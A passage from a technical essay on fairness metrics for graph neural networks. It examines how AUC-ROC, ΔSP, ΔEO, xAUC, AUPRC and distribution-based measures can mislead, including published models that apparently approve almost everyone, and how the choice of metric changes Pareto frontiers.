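In the top and bottom rows of the table, every node receives the same prediction, so both gaps are zero. This can also happen at the usual threshold of 0.5. If we halve all eight scores, AUC-ROC is still 15/16, but the highest score is now 0.45, so no node is predicted positive.

In *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) trained FairGNN on the NBA graph to predict whether a player earns more than the league median. They kept the checkpoint with the highest AUC-ROC on validation data. On the test data, it had an AUC-ROC of 79.80%, and its ΔSP and ΔEO were both 0. It dominates the three other FairGNN checkpoints they reported for that graph, which had AUC-ROCs from 76.73% to 78.16% and gaps that were all above zero.

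Its accuracy, however, was 47.89%, against 69% to 71% for the others, and its F1 score was 0. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. An F1 of 0 means that the model identified no true positives. Because both gaps are also 0, the model almost certainly made no positive predictions. The ranking may still be useful, since a lower threshold would produce some positive predictions, but nobody measured the gaps at such a threshold.

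A model that predicts a positive outcome for everyone is harder to spot. If a share p of the labels is positive, its accuracy is p and its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On the German graph, where 700 of the 1,000 clients are good credit risks, such a model has an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 82.4%, and both gaps are zero. In the same benchmark, FairGNN averaged an accuracy of 69.84%, an F1 of 82.11% and a ΔSP of 1.78 points on this graph.

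### Working back to the decisions

Accuracy and F1 together determine how many people a model classified correctly on each side. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives

share of true positives = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

and subtracting the result from accuracy leaves the share of true negatives. For FairGNN on the German graph, the true negatives come to about 6 in every 1,000 clients, although 300 in every 1,000 are bad risks. The model approved nearly everyone.

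*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed FairMIB, which learns separate representations from the features, the edges and the spread of features along the edges, and combines them while limiting what they retain about the sensitive attribute. The table shows the calculation for FairMIB and six of the paper's comparison models on the German graph. GRAFair also limits what the representation retains, and DAB-GNN separates bias in the features from bias in the edges. The last column is approximate because it comes from averages over five runs.

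| Model | AUC-ROC | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | Bad risks identified, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GCN | 73.49 | 71.04 | 80.76 | 33.75 | 100 |
| EDITS | 69.41 | 70.22 | 81.55 | 4.05 | 44 |
| NIFTY | 68.78 | 69.92 | 81.40 | 5.73 | 41 |
| GRAFair | 70.32 | 70.06 | 81.95 | 0.91 | 21 |
| DAB-GNN | 66.59 | 70.12 | 82.16 | 1.19 | 13 |
| FairGNN | 67.35 | 69.68 | 82.01 | 3.49 | 6 |
| FairMIB | 65.55 | 70.24 | 82.45 | 0.38 | 3 |
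| Everyone positive | any | 70.00 | 82.35 | 0 | 0 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues highlight that FairMIB cut ΔSP by 98.8% relative to the GCN. Approving every client would have cut it by 100%.

Four of the five FairMIB models very likely made no distinctions between clients. Across the five runs, ΔSP averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.76, and ΔEO averaged 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.34. Both standard deviations are twice the mean, which is the maximum for five non-negative numbers (in the version that divides by five) and occurs only when four of them are zero. The published means and standard deviations of accuracy and F1 also match four runs that approve everyone plus one with an accuracy of 71.2% and an F1 of 82.9%.

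The same arithmetic affects a result that Qian and colleagues use to criticise the Credit graph. Their MLP had an average ΔSP of 2.26 points, far below the GCN's 11.47, which they cite as a sign that the edges are unhelpful. But the MLP's standard deviation was 4.51, twice its mean. That spread and the figures for ΔEO, accuracy and F1 are consistent with four of the five runs predicting "no default" for everyone. The remaining run would then have had a ΔSP of about 11.3 points, almost the same as the GCN's average. The MLP's higher AUC-ROC, 71.36% against 67.61%, does not depend on the threshold, so it still supports their doubts about the edges.

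On the Credit graph, predicting "no default" for everyone gives an accuracy of 77.9%, about four points higher than that of the GCN in *FairGP* (2024). A fairness method can therefore appear to improve accuracy by predicting "no default" more often. *FairGP* reports that FairSIN raised accuracy on this graph from the GCN's 73.87% to 78.09% and cut ΔSP from 12.86 to 1.85 points, while AUC-ROC fell slightly. FairSIN seems to have moved towards constant predictions, but the results table has no F1 scores to check this.

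FairMIB's results on other graphs don't have this problem. On the Bail graph, which Agarwal and colleagues built from the records of 18,876 defendants, FairMIB's accuracy was 85.6%, while always predicting the most common class would give 62.4%.

### Comparisons within and across groups

A single AUC-ROC value can also hide which people the model ranks wrongly. Each positive-negative pair either comes from one group or joins two groups, and in the eight-node example the sixteen pairs divide equally:

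| Positive node from | Negative node from | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 of 4 |
| B | B | 4 of 4 |
| A | B | 4 of 4 |
| B | A | 3 of 4 |

The model ranks nodes perfectly within each group, so each group's separate AUC-ROC is 1 and comparing the two values would show no difference. Its only mistake is to rank a positive node from group B below a negative node from group A.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced a measure for such mistakes, the cross-group AUC or xAUC:

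xAUC(a, b) = P( a random positive from group a scores higher than a random negative from group b )

The xAUC disparity is the difference between xAUC(a, b) and xAUC(b, a). In the example, xAUC(A, B) is 1 and xAUC(B, A) is 0.75, so the disparity is 0.25. Like AUC-ROC, the xAUC disparity requires no threshold.

Kallus and Zhou also show that the ordinary AUC-ROC is a weighted average of all four comparisons. Each comparison's weight is the share of positives that belong to its first group times the share of negatives that belong to its second. In the example every weight is ¼, so the AUC-ROC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 = 15/16.

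The weights can be very unequal on real data. Qian and colleagues count 1,955 positive and 730 negative members in the smaller age group on the Credit graph, out of 23,364 positives and 6,636 negatives overall. Pairs within that group make up only 0.9% of all positive-negative pairs. If a model went from ranking these pairs perfectly to ranking them at random, and nothing else changed, overall AUC-ROC would fall by less than half a percentage point.

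Kallus and Zhou's main example was COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The developer of the COMPAS tool had defended it partly by pointing out that its AUC-ROC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the data, with "did not reoffend" as the positive label. Within-group AUC-ROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). But the model ranked a non-reoffending Black defendant above a reoffending white defendant only 60.4% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3%. Switching to an algorithm designed to optimise the ranking barely changed these results.

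Differences in base rates can produce a disparity in xAUC even when the scores have no defect. Suppose every score is exactly the true probability of a positive label. Half of group A scores 0.8 and half scores 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.6 and half scores 0.2. AUC-ROC is 0.71 within each group, but xAUC(A, B) is 0.89 and xAUC(B, A) is 0.56, because group A's base rate is 60% and group B's is 40%. Kallus and Zhou accept that calling such a difference unfair assumes a view about which people should face equal risks of being ranked wrongly.

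### AUC against xAUC disparity

With xAUC disparity on one axis and AUC-ROC on the other, neither quantity depends on a threshold. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FairPOT*, drew plots of this kind for a method that adjusts scores after training. FairPOT works as follows:

1. It takes the scores of the disadvantaged group, defined as the group whose positives more often rank below the other group's negatives.
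2. It matches these scores to the advantaged group's scores by optimal transport, which finds the assignment with the smallest total squared change. For groups of equal size, this pairs the highest score with the highest, the second highest with the second highest, and so on.
3. It replaces only the top share λ of the disadvantaged group's scores with their matches and leaves the rest alone.

In the eight-node example, λ = 0.5 would raise group B's two highest scores from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.7. AUC-ROC would become 1 and the xAUC disparity would become 0. But with real data, the adjustment also raises some negatives in the disadvantaged group, and these can then score higher than positives in the other group.

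Liu, Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, measured AUC-ROC and disparity on test data at each value, and removed the dominated points to obtain a frontier. They used four tabular datasets: a synthetic one, bank marketing records, COMPAS, and clinical records for predicting autism. On the first three, FairPOT had a higher average AUC-ROC than three earlier adjustment methods at every level of disparity. On the autism data, a method that moves both groups' scores to a common distribution had a smaller disparity but substantially reduced AUC-ROC. Some values of λ made both measures worse than no adjustment. FairPOT needs only scores and group labels, so it could process the output of a GNN, but the experiments did not include one.

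If neither axis depends on a threshold, the plot doesn't measure the fairness of the eventual decisions. Suppose we multiply group A's scores in the example by 0.6, which gives 0.54, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.12. Every positive node now outranks every negative node, regardless of group, so AUC-ROC is 1 and the xAUC disparity is 0. But at a threshold of 0.41, the model approves both of group A's positive nodes and only one of group B's, so ΔEO is 0.5. Any metric that summarizes the scores as a whole has the same limitation, including those that compare the groups' full score distributions.

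### Errors near the top of the ranking

Sometimes only the highest scores matter, for example when a clinic can examine only one patient in ten. Liu, Shen and colleagues therefore calculated a partial AUC, which uses only pairs in which both people score in the top fraction α. On the autism data, their unmodified model had an AUC-ROC of 0.77 over all patients but a partial AUC of 0.63.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a more common choice. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, rather than the 0.5 they give for AUC-ROC, so an AUPRC of 0.60 is strong if 5% of people are positive and weak if half are.

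McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote the two areas in a form that makes the difference visible:

AUC-ROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − P(y = 0) × E[ FPR(t) / P(score > t) ]

AUC-ROC and AUPRC can both be written as expectations over thresholds t drawn from the scores of the positive cases. AUPRC divides the false positive rate at t by the share of people who score above t. That share is small at high thresholds, so false positives near the top of the ranking count for more in AUPRC.

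In the ranking − + + + − + − −, ordered from highest to lowest, + marks a positive person and − a negative one. Swapping either the first two people or the fifth and sixth corrects one wrongly ordered pair and raises AUC-ROC from 11/16 to 12/16. AUPRC, calculated as the average precision at each positive, rises from 0.65 to 0.77 if the first two are swapped, but only to 0.68 if the fifth and sixth are.

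Choosing models by AUPRC can favour one demographic group if positives are much more common in it. Members of that group tend to have higher scores, and corrections among them raise AUPRC the most. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUC-ROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it for the group with the higher base rate and worsened it for the other.

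The evidence from real data is weaker. On four tabular datasets, with sex and race as sensitive attributes, the results were mixed where groups had similar base rates, and the bias of AUPRC grew as the base rates diverged. McDermott and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate and that this group's base rate approaches zero. Still, their results undermine the common advice to prefer AUPRC whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for searches in which false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests.

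### What to report with AUC-ROC

The best metric to report alongside AUC-ROC depends on how the scores will be used. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions made separately for each person from decisions that allocate a fixed number of places, and known thresholds from uncertain ones. The table combines their recommendations with those of McDermott and colleagues.

| Use of the scores | Suitable measure |
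|---|---|
| Separate decisions, known threshold, errors equally costly | accuracy at that threshold |
| Separate decisions, known threshold, unequal costs | net benefit, which weights false positives by their relative cost |
| Separate decisions, threshold not yet known | Brier score or log loss |
| A known number of places | precision among the people selected |
| An unknown number of places | AUC-ROC |
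| Search for rare positives, without fairness concerns | AUPRC |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its label (1 or 0), so lower is better. Unlike AUC-ROC, it gets worse when scores are on the wrong scale. Halving the eight scores in the example raises it from 0.125 to 0.231.

F1 is useful when true negatives don't matter, as in a search for rare cases. For credit decisions, it depends heavily on which label counts as positive. On the German graph, FairMIB's F1 is 82% with good risks as positives, but about 2% with bad risks as positives, calculated from the averages. The same change lowers the unmodified GCN's F1 from 81% to about 41%.

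A plot that uses ΔSP or ΔEO should also report at least the accuracy at the threshold that produced the gap and the share of each group predicted positive. Accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy of the best constant prediction. For example, *FairProp* reports losing at most 0.4% accuracy in node classification while greatly reducing the parity gap. On a graph like Credit, even a gain in accuracy would not rule out constant predictions, but the positive rates would show whether the predictions were constant.

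Some papers don't use AUC-ROC. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues plot accuracy instead, and *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) uses accuracy and F1. Flores and colleagues warn that AUC-ROC averages performance over thresholds according to each model's own score distribution, so it in effect evaluates each model on a different mixture of error costs.

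There are also good reasons to keep AUC-ROC. A badly placed threshold, which is easy to change after training, does not lower the score of a good ranking, and correcting any wrongly ordered pair raises the score by the same amount. AUC-ROC can also show a loss that accuracy and F1 miss. On the German graph, FairMIB's accuracy is 0.8 points below the unmodified GCN's and its F1 is 1.7 points higher, but its AUC-ROC is 7.9 points lower.

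## How the choice of discrimination metric changes the frontier

PostProcess+ has the smallest ΔSP and the largest ΔEO of the nine GCN models that Merchant and Castillo trained on the German graph. It therefore looks like the fairest model on a plot of AUC-ROC against ΔSP, but the least fair on a plot against ΔEO.

### The German models with ΔEO

The table adds ΔEO to the figures for the nine models. Both gaps are in percentage points, and the last two columns follow from the definition of dominance.

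| Model | AUC-ROC | ΔSP | ΔEO | Dominated on AUC-ROC and ΔEO by | Dominated on all three by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFR-X | 0.698 | 4.204 | 2.612 | none | none |
| EDITS | 0.695 | 3.625 | 2.215 | none | none |
| Unaware | 0.688 | 2.878 | 1.690 | none | none |
| Unmodified GCN | 0.687 | 5.156 | 1.260 | none | none |
| PostProcess- | 0.682 | 3.250 | 2.242 | EDITS, Unaware, unmodified GCN | Unaware |
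| PostProcess+ | 0.670 | 1.082 | 3.668 | five models | none |
| NIFTY | 0.658 | 2.182 | 3.094 | five models | none |
| PFR-A | 0.643 | 2.068 | 1.540 | unmodified GCN | none |
| PFR-AX | 0.638 | 3.878 | 2.112 | Unaware, unmodified GCN, PFR-A | Unaware, PFR-A |

With ΔEO on the vertical axis, the frontier consists of PFR-X, EDITS, Unaware and the unmodified GCN. The unmodified GCN has the largest ΔSP of the nine models but the smallest ΔEO, so all eight interventions increased ΔEO.

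PostProcess+'s position on the frontier depends on the metric because it lowers ΔSP by randomly flipping some of the protected group's negative predictions, without using the true labels. Suppose a model predicts a positive outcome for 80% of the protected group and 85% of the other group, and correctly identifies 90% of the truly positive people in both. Flipping a quarter of the protected group's negative predictions raises its positive prediction rate to 85%, which reduces ΔSP to 0. But it also raises that group's true positive rate from 90% to 92.5%, so ΔEO grows from 0 to 2.5 points. Merchant and Castillo's GCN results on the Credit graph follow the same pattern. From the unmodified model to PostProcess- to PostProcess+, ΔSP falls from 2.518 to 1.962 to 1.396, while ΔEO rises from 1.332 to 1.430 to 1.890.

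ΔEO is also the noisier of the two metrics, because it uses only people whose true label is positive. About 140 of the 200 test clients on the German graph are good risks, so the group with fewer of them has at most 70. One changed prediction among those clients moves a run's ΔEO by at least 1.4 points and the five-run average by almost 0.3. ΔEO varies by 2.4 points across the table, which is equivalent to at most about eight such changes across the five runs.

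### Three metrics at once

Seven of the nine models are non-dominated when AUC-ROC, ΔSP and ΔEO are considered together. NIFTY and PFR-A are on neither two-metric frontier, but no other model matches or beats either of them on all three metrics. For example, PostProcess+ beats NIFTY on AUC-ROC and ΔSP but has a larger ΔEO. The two dominated models are PostProcess- and PFR-AX, which Merchant and Castillo single out for their trade-offs on this graph.

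Frontiers grow in this way because each new metric adds a condition that a dominating model has to meet. Among the 36 pairs that the nine models form, one model dominates the other in 12 pairs on AUC-ROC and ΔSP, in 17 on AUC-ROC and ΔEO, and in only 3 on all three metrics. A model already on the frontier loses its place only if another model ties with it on every old metric and beats it on the new one.

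The same calculation for all twelve of Merchant and Castillo's combinations of graph and GNN gives an average of 2.8 frontier models with ΔSP, 3.0 with ΔEO and 4.7 with both. ΔSP and ΔEO give the same frontier only for GIN on Pokec-z and for GCN on the Credit graph, where PFR-X is best on all three metrics.

These sizes are close to what chance would produce. If nine models had random, unrelated values on every metric, an average of 2.8 would be non-dominated on two metrics, 4.8 on three and 6.4 on four. A place on a frontier with several metrics is therefore weak evidence that a method is good. It is better to first choose the metrics that matter for the decision at hand and plot only those.

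### What each metric asks for

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | the share of people predicted positive | an employer or university that has to select groups in equal proportion |
| Equal opportunity | the share of truly positive people predicted positive | creditworthy applicants, or patients who will develop a disease |
| Equalised odds | the same share, and also the share of truly negative people predicted positive | defendants, who can be detained because of a false "high risk" label |
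| Predictive parity | the share of positive predictions that are correct (precision) | a judge who wants "high risk" to mean the same for every group |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend. Statistical parity also has the practical advantage that it can be calculated without true labels. A lender can measure ΔSP over all applicants, even though it cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. Calculating equal opportunity and equalised odds requires those labels, so the results are only as reliable as the labels.

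The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores was about which of these criteria to use. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating, which violates equalised odds. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis of the data supports both findings.

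### Both gaps can be zero

Merchant and Castillo noticed that reductions in ΔSP and ΔEO did not go together. They suggest that this is partly due to Chouldechova's impossibility theorem, under which the two criteria "cannot be optimized simultaneously". But both gaps can be zero in the same model, even if the groups have different base rates.

The rate of positive predictions in a group depends on its base rate p and its two error-related rates:

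P(ŷ = 1) = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose the base rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and we want a true positive rate of 0.8 and a positive prediction rate of 0.4 in both groups. Solving for FPR gives 0.16 / 0.7 = 0.229 in the first group and 0 in the second. For 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Base rate 0.3 | Base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 300 | 500 |
| True positives | 240 | 400 |
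| False positives | 160 | 0 |
| Predicted positive | 400 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 0% |
| Precision | 60% | 100% |

ΔSP and ΔEO are both zero, but the equalised odds gap is 22.9 points and a positive prediction is much less reliable in the first group. Whenever a model's true positive rate is above its rate of positive predictions, the group with the lower base rate needs a higher false positive rate to keep ΔSP and ΔEO at zero.

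Full equalised odds does conflict with statistical parity. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's positive prediction rate from the other's gives

ΔSP = | p(A) − p(B) | × | TPR − FPR |

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, truly positive and truly negative people are equally likely to receive a positive prediction, so the predictions carry no information about the label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) derives this result for yes-or-no predictions, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports the corresponding result for scores.

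The formula also gives the size of the conflict. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, a model that satisfies equalised odds has a ΔSP of 14 points. On the Credit graph, the counts by Qian and colleagues imply base rates of 72.8% in the smaller age group and 78.4% in the larger, so any model that satisfies equalised odds would have a ΔSP of at most 5.6 points on those data. The GCN in the same benchmark averaged 11.47 points, so the difference in base rates cannot account for all of its gap.

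### What Chouldechova proved

Chouldechova's theorem is about predictive parity. In any group, the error rates, the base rate and the precision satisfy

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates p, their false positive rates must differ. (In the example with both gaps at zero, the first group's false positive rate is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8 = 0.229.) In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

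Chouldechova defines statistical parity but does not use it in the rest of the analysis, so the theorem does not support Merchant and Castillo's explanation. Predictive parity also does not always conflict with ΔEO. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, show that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold when base rates are unequal, as long as the false positive rates differ.

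Merchant and Castillo's results have simpler explanations. The unmodified GCN's ΔEO on the German graph was already small, PostProcess+ chooses its setting by ΔSP alone, and a few predictions can change the order of the models. In other experiments, both gaps shrank together. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that FairMIB's ΔSP and ΔEO on Pokec-z were 51.1% and 53.6% below those of its strongest competitors. The larger reductions they report on the German graph are less informative because FairMIB approved almost everyone there.

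### Methods built for one metric

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues ran a larger test of how targeting one metric affects another. They started from neural sheaf diffusion, a GNN that treats message passing like the spread of heat and gives each edge learned matrices instead of the single weight a simpler GNN uses. As heat spreads, some patterns of hot and cold nodes fade quickly and others last. If a lasting pattern lines up with group membership, the difference between the groups remains in the predictions.

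Their three methods make these differences fade faster:

- FVP subtracts part of the difference between the groups' averages in every round of message passing.
- FSP finds the slowest-fading patterns that correlate with group membership and speeds up their decay.
- FSF does much the same with a polynomial filter, which avoids adding a separate correction for each pattern.

All three methods aim at statistical parity by trying to shrink the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, which is calculated without the true labels. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues combined each method with three types of edge matrix, for nine variants in total. The table lists ΔSP, then a second gap, which they label ΔEO. Both are averages over five datasets, in percentage points.

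| Edge matrices | Unmodified | FVP | FSP | FSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 11.42 / 4.64 | 5.10 / 6.09 | 7.44 / 8.15 | 5.99 / 6.28 |
| Orthogonal | 12.75 / 3.12 | 10.99 / 17.02 | 5.54 / 5.04 | 9.07 / 11.86 |
| General | 10.41 / 3.56 | 17.10 / 8.67 | 4.69 / 7.53 | 9.16 / 10.43 |

Eight of the nine variants have a smaller ΔSP than the unmodified model with the same type of matrix, but all nine have a larger second gap, ranging from 5.04 to 17.02 points. The highest value belongs to orthogonal FVP and comes mostly from its failure on the German data, where the gap was 63.16 points and accuracy was only 30.4%. Over the other four datasets, its gap averages 5.5 points.

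Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call the second gap "Equal Odds" in one place and "Equal Opportunity" in another, and give no formula, so it is unclear what the gap measures. Their discussion also quotes 3.47% and 15.82% for two variants, but the table lists them at 5.04 and 17.02.

The results for individual datasets raise a more serious problem. On the NBA graph, orthogonal FSP has an accuracy of 38.61%, an F1 of 55.71% and a ΔSP of 0, which are the values for a model that predicts a positive outcome for everyone. Equal opportunity and equalised odds would both give such a model a gap of 0, but the second gap in the table is 4.97. Several models on the German data also predict a positive outcome for everyone, and their second gap is 6.40. A gap in precision would behave this way, because such a model's precision in each group is the group's base rate.

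These figures are therefore poor evidence about ΔEO, although they do suggest that a method can reduce ΔSP while another group gap grows. Even that comparison makes some of the unmodified models look fairer than they are. The unmodified diagonal model predicted a negative outcome for everyone in the German data, so its second gap there was zero, which lowered its average.

### Equal averages, unequal scores

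Statistical parity has a stronger form, in which a model's scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the groups' rates of positive predictions are equal at every threshold. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual metrics cannot establish this. It uses ΔDP for both the difference in the rate of positive predictions at one threshold, which is ΔSP, and the difference between the groups' average scores.

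In one of their examples, the first group has five people, four with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and the second has six people, all with a score of 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the difference in average scores is zero, but a threshold of 0.45 gives a positive prediction to 20% of the first group and 100% of the second. A ΔSP of zero at one threshold also doesn't rule out a gap at another.

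Han and colleagues propose two replacements. Let f be the density of the scores in a group, and let F(x) be the share of the group with a score of at most x. Then

ABPC = ∫ | f_A(x) − f_B(x) | dx

ABCC = ∫ | F_A(x) − F_B(x) | dx

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The names stand for the area between the probability density curves and the area between the cumulative distribution curves. ABPC ranges from 0 to 2 and ABCC from 0 to 1. Either is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

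ABCC is easier to interpret because it equals the average of ΔSP over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the eight-node example, ΔSP is 0.5 for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, 0.25 over four intervals of length 0.1, and zero elsewhere, so ABCC is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. In the example with equal averages, ABCC is 0.16.

ABPC measures how much the distributions overlap, regardless of how far apart the scores are. In the example with equal averages, no score occurs in both groups, so ABPC is 2, its maximum, although most of the scores differ by only 0.1. Estimating it requires a smoothed density, so the result depends on how much smoothing the researcher chooses. ABCC needs no smoothing, and its estimation error shrinks faster as the sample grows. But ABCC depends on the scale of the scores, so halving all eight scores in the eight-node example would halve it to 0.1. ABPC stays the same under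 any reversible rescaling.

Changing the discrimination metric can change the frontier. Han and colleagues trained three neural networks on US census data to predict employment, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The first was unmodified, the second had a penalty on the difference in average scores between genders, and the third was trained against an adversary trained to predict gender from the scores. Results are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

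| Model | Accuracy | ΔSP | Difference in average scores | ABPC | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.78 | 5.49 | 6.73 | 42.18 | 7.12 |
| Penalty | 81.57 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 22.40 | 3.30 |
| Adversary | 77.71 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 3.67 | 0.97 |

On accuracy and ΔSP, the model with the penalty dominates the one with the adversary, although the difference in ΔSP is well within the spread across runs. On accuracy and ABCC, all three models are on the frontier. The penalty brought the groups' average scores together but left their score distributions quite different, so comparing only the averages makes that model look fairer than it is.

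Graph methods that equalise group means can still leave the rest of the groups' distributions different. *FairProp*, from October 2026, equalises the means and reports parity gaps 5 to 33 times smaller than those of the GNN it modifies. Reporting ABCC as well would show whether the full distributions match.

ABPC and ABCC are most useful when the threshold may change, as when a university admits a different number of students each year. If a lender will always use the same threshold, ΔSP at that threshold describes the decisions better. Neither ABPC nor ABCC uses the true labels, so they don't measure whether the positive predictions are correct.

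### Which group loses

The absolute value in ΔSP and ΔEO removes the direction of the gap. On the Credit graph, Merchant and Castillo changed more and more of the protected group's negative predictions to positive. ΔSP first fell, then rose because the other group was now at a disadvantage. Two models on either side of the minimum can have the same ΔSP while favouring different groups, and a plot would show them at the same height.

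The size of the gap also doesn't show how well the model does on each group. In the eight-node example, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.35 both give a ΔEO of zero, but the model finds every positive node at 0.35 and misses half of them in each group at 0.75. Both thresholds give the same point on a plot of AUC-ROC against ΔEO, because AUC-ROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

A method can therefore reduce a gap by making the better-off group worse off, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call levelling down. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than white patients. Suppose it finds 70% of future cases among Black patients and 90% among white patients. Calling more Black patients for screening might raise the first figure to 80%, though some of the extra scans would be unnecessary.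 If raising it further would lead to too many unnecessary scans, a method can still close the remaining gap by lowering the second figure to 80%. This reduces ΔEO from 10 points to zero, but nobody's cancer is found earlier, and the system misses 100 more of every 1,000 cases among white patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that parity requires equal positive rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be. It can be anything from 0% to 100%, and most methods use the rate that reduces accuracy least. Accuracy falls least when the changed predictions are the ones with the lowest confidence, and both groups have some of these. Lowering one group's rate while raising the other's therefore usually reduces accuracy less than raising only the disadvantaged group's rate until the two match.

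Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. One example, which reweighted the training data in a tabular version of the German credit dataset, reached parity by improving the result for women and worsening it for men. These tests do not show that the losses were avoidable. If a bank has a fixed number of loans to give, one group can gain only if the other loses, and they do not count a loss as levelling down when it is needed for the other group's gain.

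*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta had to reduce differences between demographic groups in who saw certain ads. Its system improved the settlement's metrics but raised the cost to advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The metrics did not require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

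PostProcess+ avoids this kind of harm because it never turns a positive prediction negative. On the German graph, it reached the smallest ΔSP without refusing anyone the unmodified GCN had approved, although some of the extra approvals would go to clients who default.

Readers cannot distinguish that result from levelling down on a plot of gaps, but they can if they see each group's own rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest going further by replacing equality with a minimum, for example by requiring the cancer system to find at least 80% of cases in every group. The version that finds 80% among Black patients and 90% among white patients already passes under that rule, so making it worse for white patients would have no benefit.

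## Whether accuracy and equal treatment must conflict

Wei and Niethammer start from the view that fairness and accuracy "actually conflict with each other". The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. A fairness requirement rules out some models, and the best remaining model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall.
2. The requirement rules out the most accurate model.
3. The labels that researchers use to measure accuracy are correct.

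The first premise holds for any constraint, but it applies only to the best possible models. A trained model may be far from the best, and an intervention can then improve both its accuracy and its fairness, as PFR-X, EDITS and deleting the sensitive attribute did on the German graph.

Wei and Niethammer give the example of a classifier that decides at random, which is fair by almost any measure but inaccurate. This shows that a fair model can be inaccurate, but not that it must be. Whether the most accurate model violates a fairness requirement depends on the data and the metric.

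### The accuracy cost of statistical parity

If the groups have different base rates, a perfect classifier violates statistical parity because it predicts the positive class at a different rate for each group. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) derives a lower bound on the error that a classifier must make if it removes this gap.

Let p be a group's base rate and r the share of the group that the model predicts positive. If r is larger than p, the surplus must consist of false positives. If r is smaller, the shortfall must consist of false negatives. Either way, the group's error rate is at least |p − r|. Under exact parity, r is the same for both groups, so

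error(A) + error(B) ≥ |p(A) − r| + |p(B) − r| ≥ |p(A) − p(B)|

The last step holds because the distances from r to the two base rates must add up to at least the distance between them. If the model has a parity gap, the bound falls by the size of the gap:

error(A) + error(B) ≥ |p(A) − p(B)| − ΔSP

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The error rates must sum to at least 0.2 under exact parity, so at least 200 of the 2,000 predictions are wrong and accuracy is at most 0.90. A model could reach this limit in several ways:

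| Predicted positive in each group | Errors in group A (base rate 0.3) | Errors in group B (base rate 0.5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 200 false negatives | 0.90 |
| 400 | 100 false positives | 100 false negatives | 0.90 |
| 500 | 200 false positives | 0 | 0.90 |

Allowing a ΔSP of 0.1 raises the limit to 0.95, and allowing 0.2 raises it to 1.

When the groups differ in size, a classifier loses the least accuracy by predicting positives at the larger group's base rate in both groups, which puts all the errors in the smaller group. The minimum loss of accuracy is the smaller group's share of the population times the difference in base rates. On the Credit graph, the smaller age group makes up 9% of clients and the base rates differ by 5.6 points, so a classifier could reach exact parity with 99.5% accuracy. A plain GCN gets about 74% on this graph, so the difference in base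 rates does not explain why a real model would lose accuracy there.

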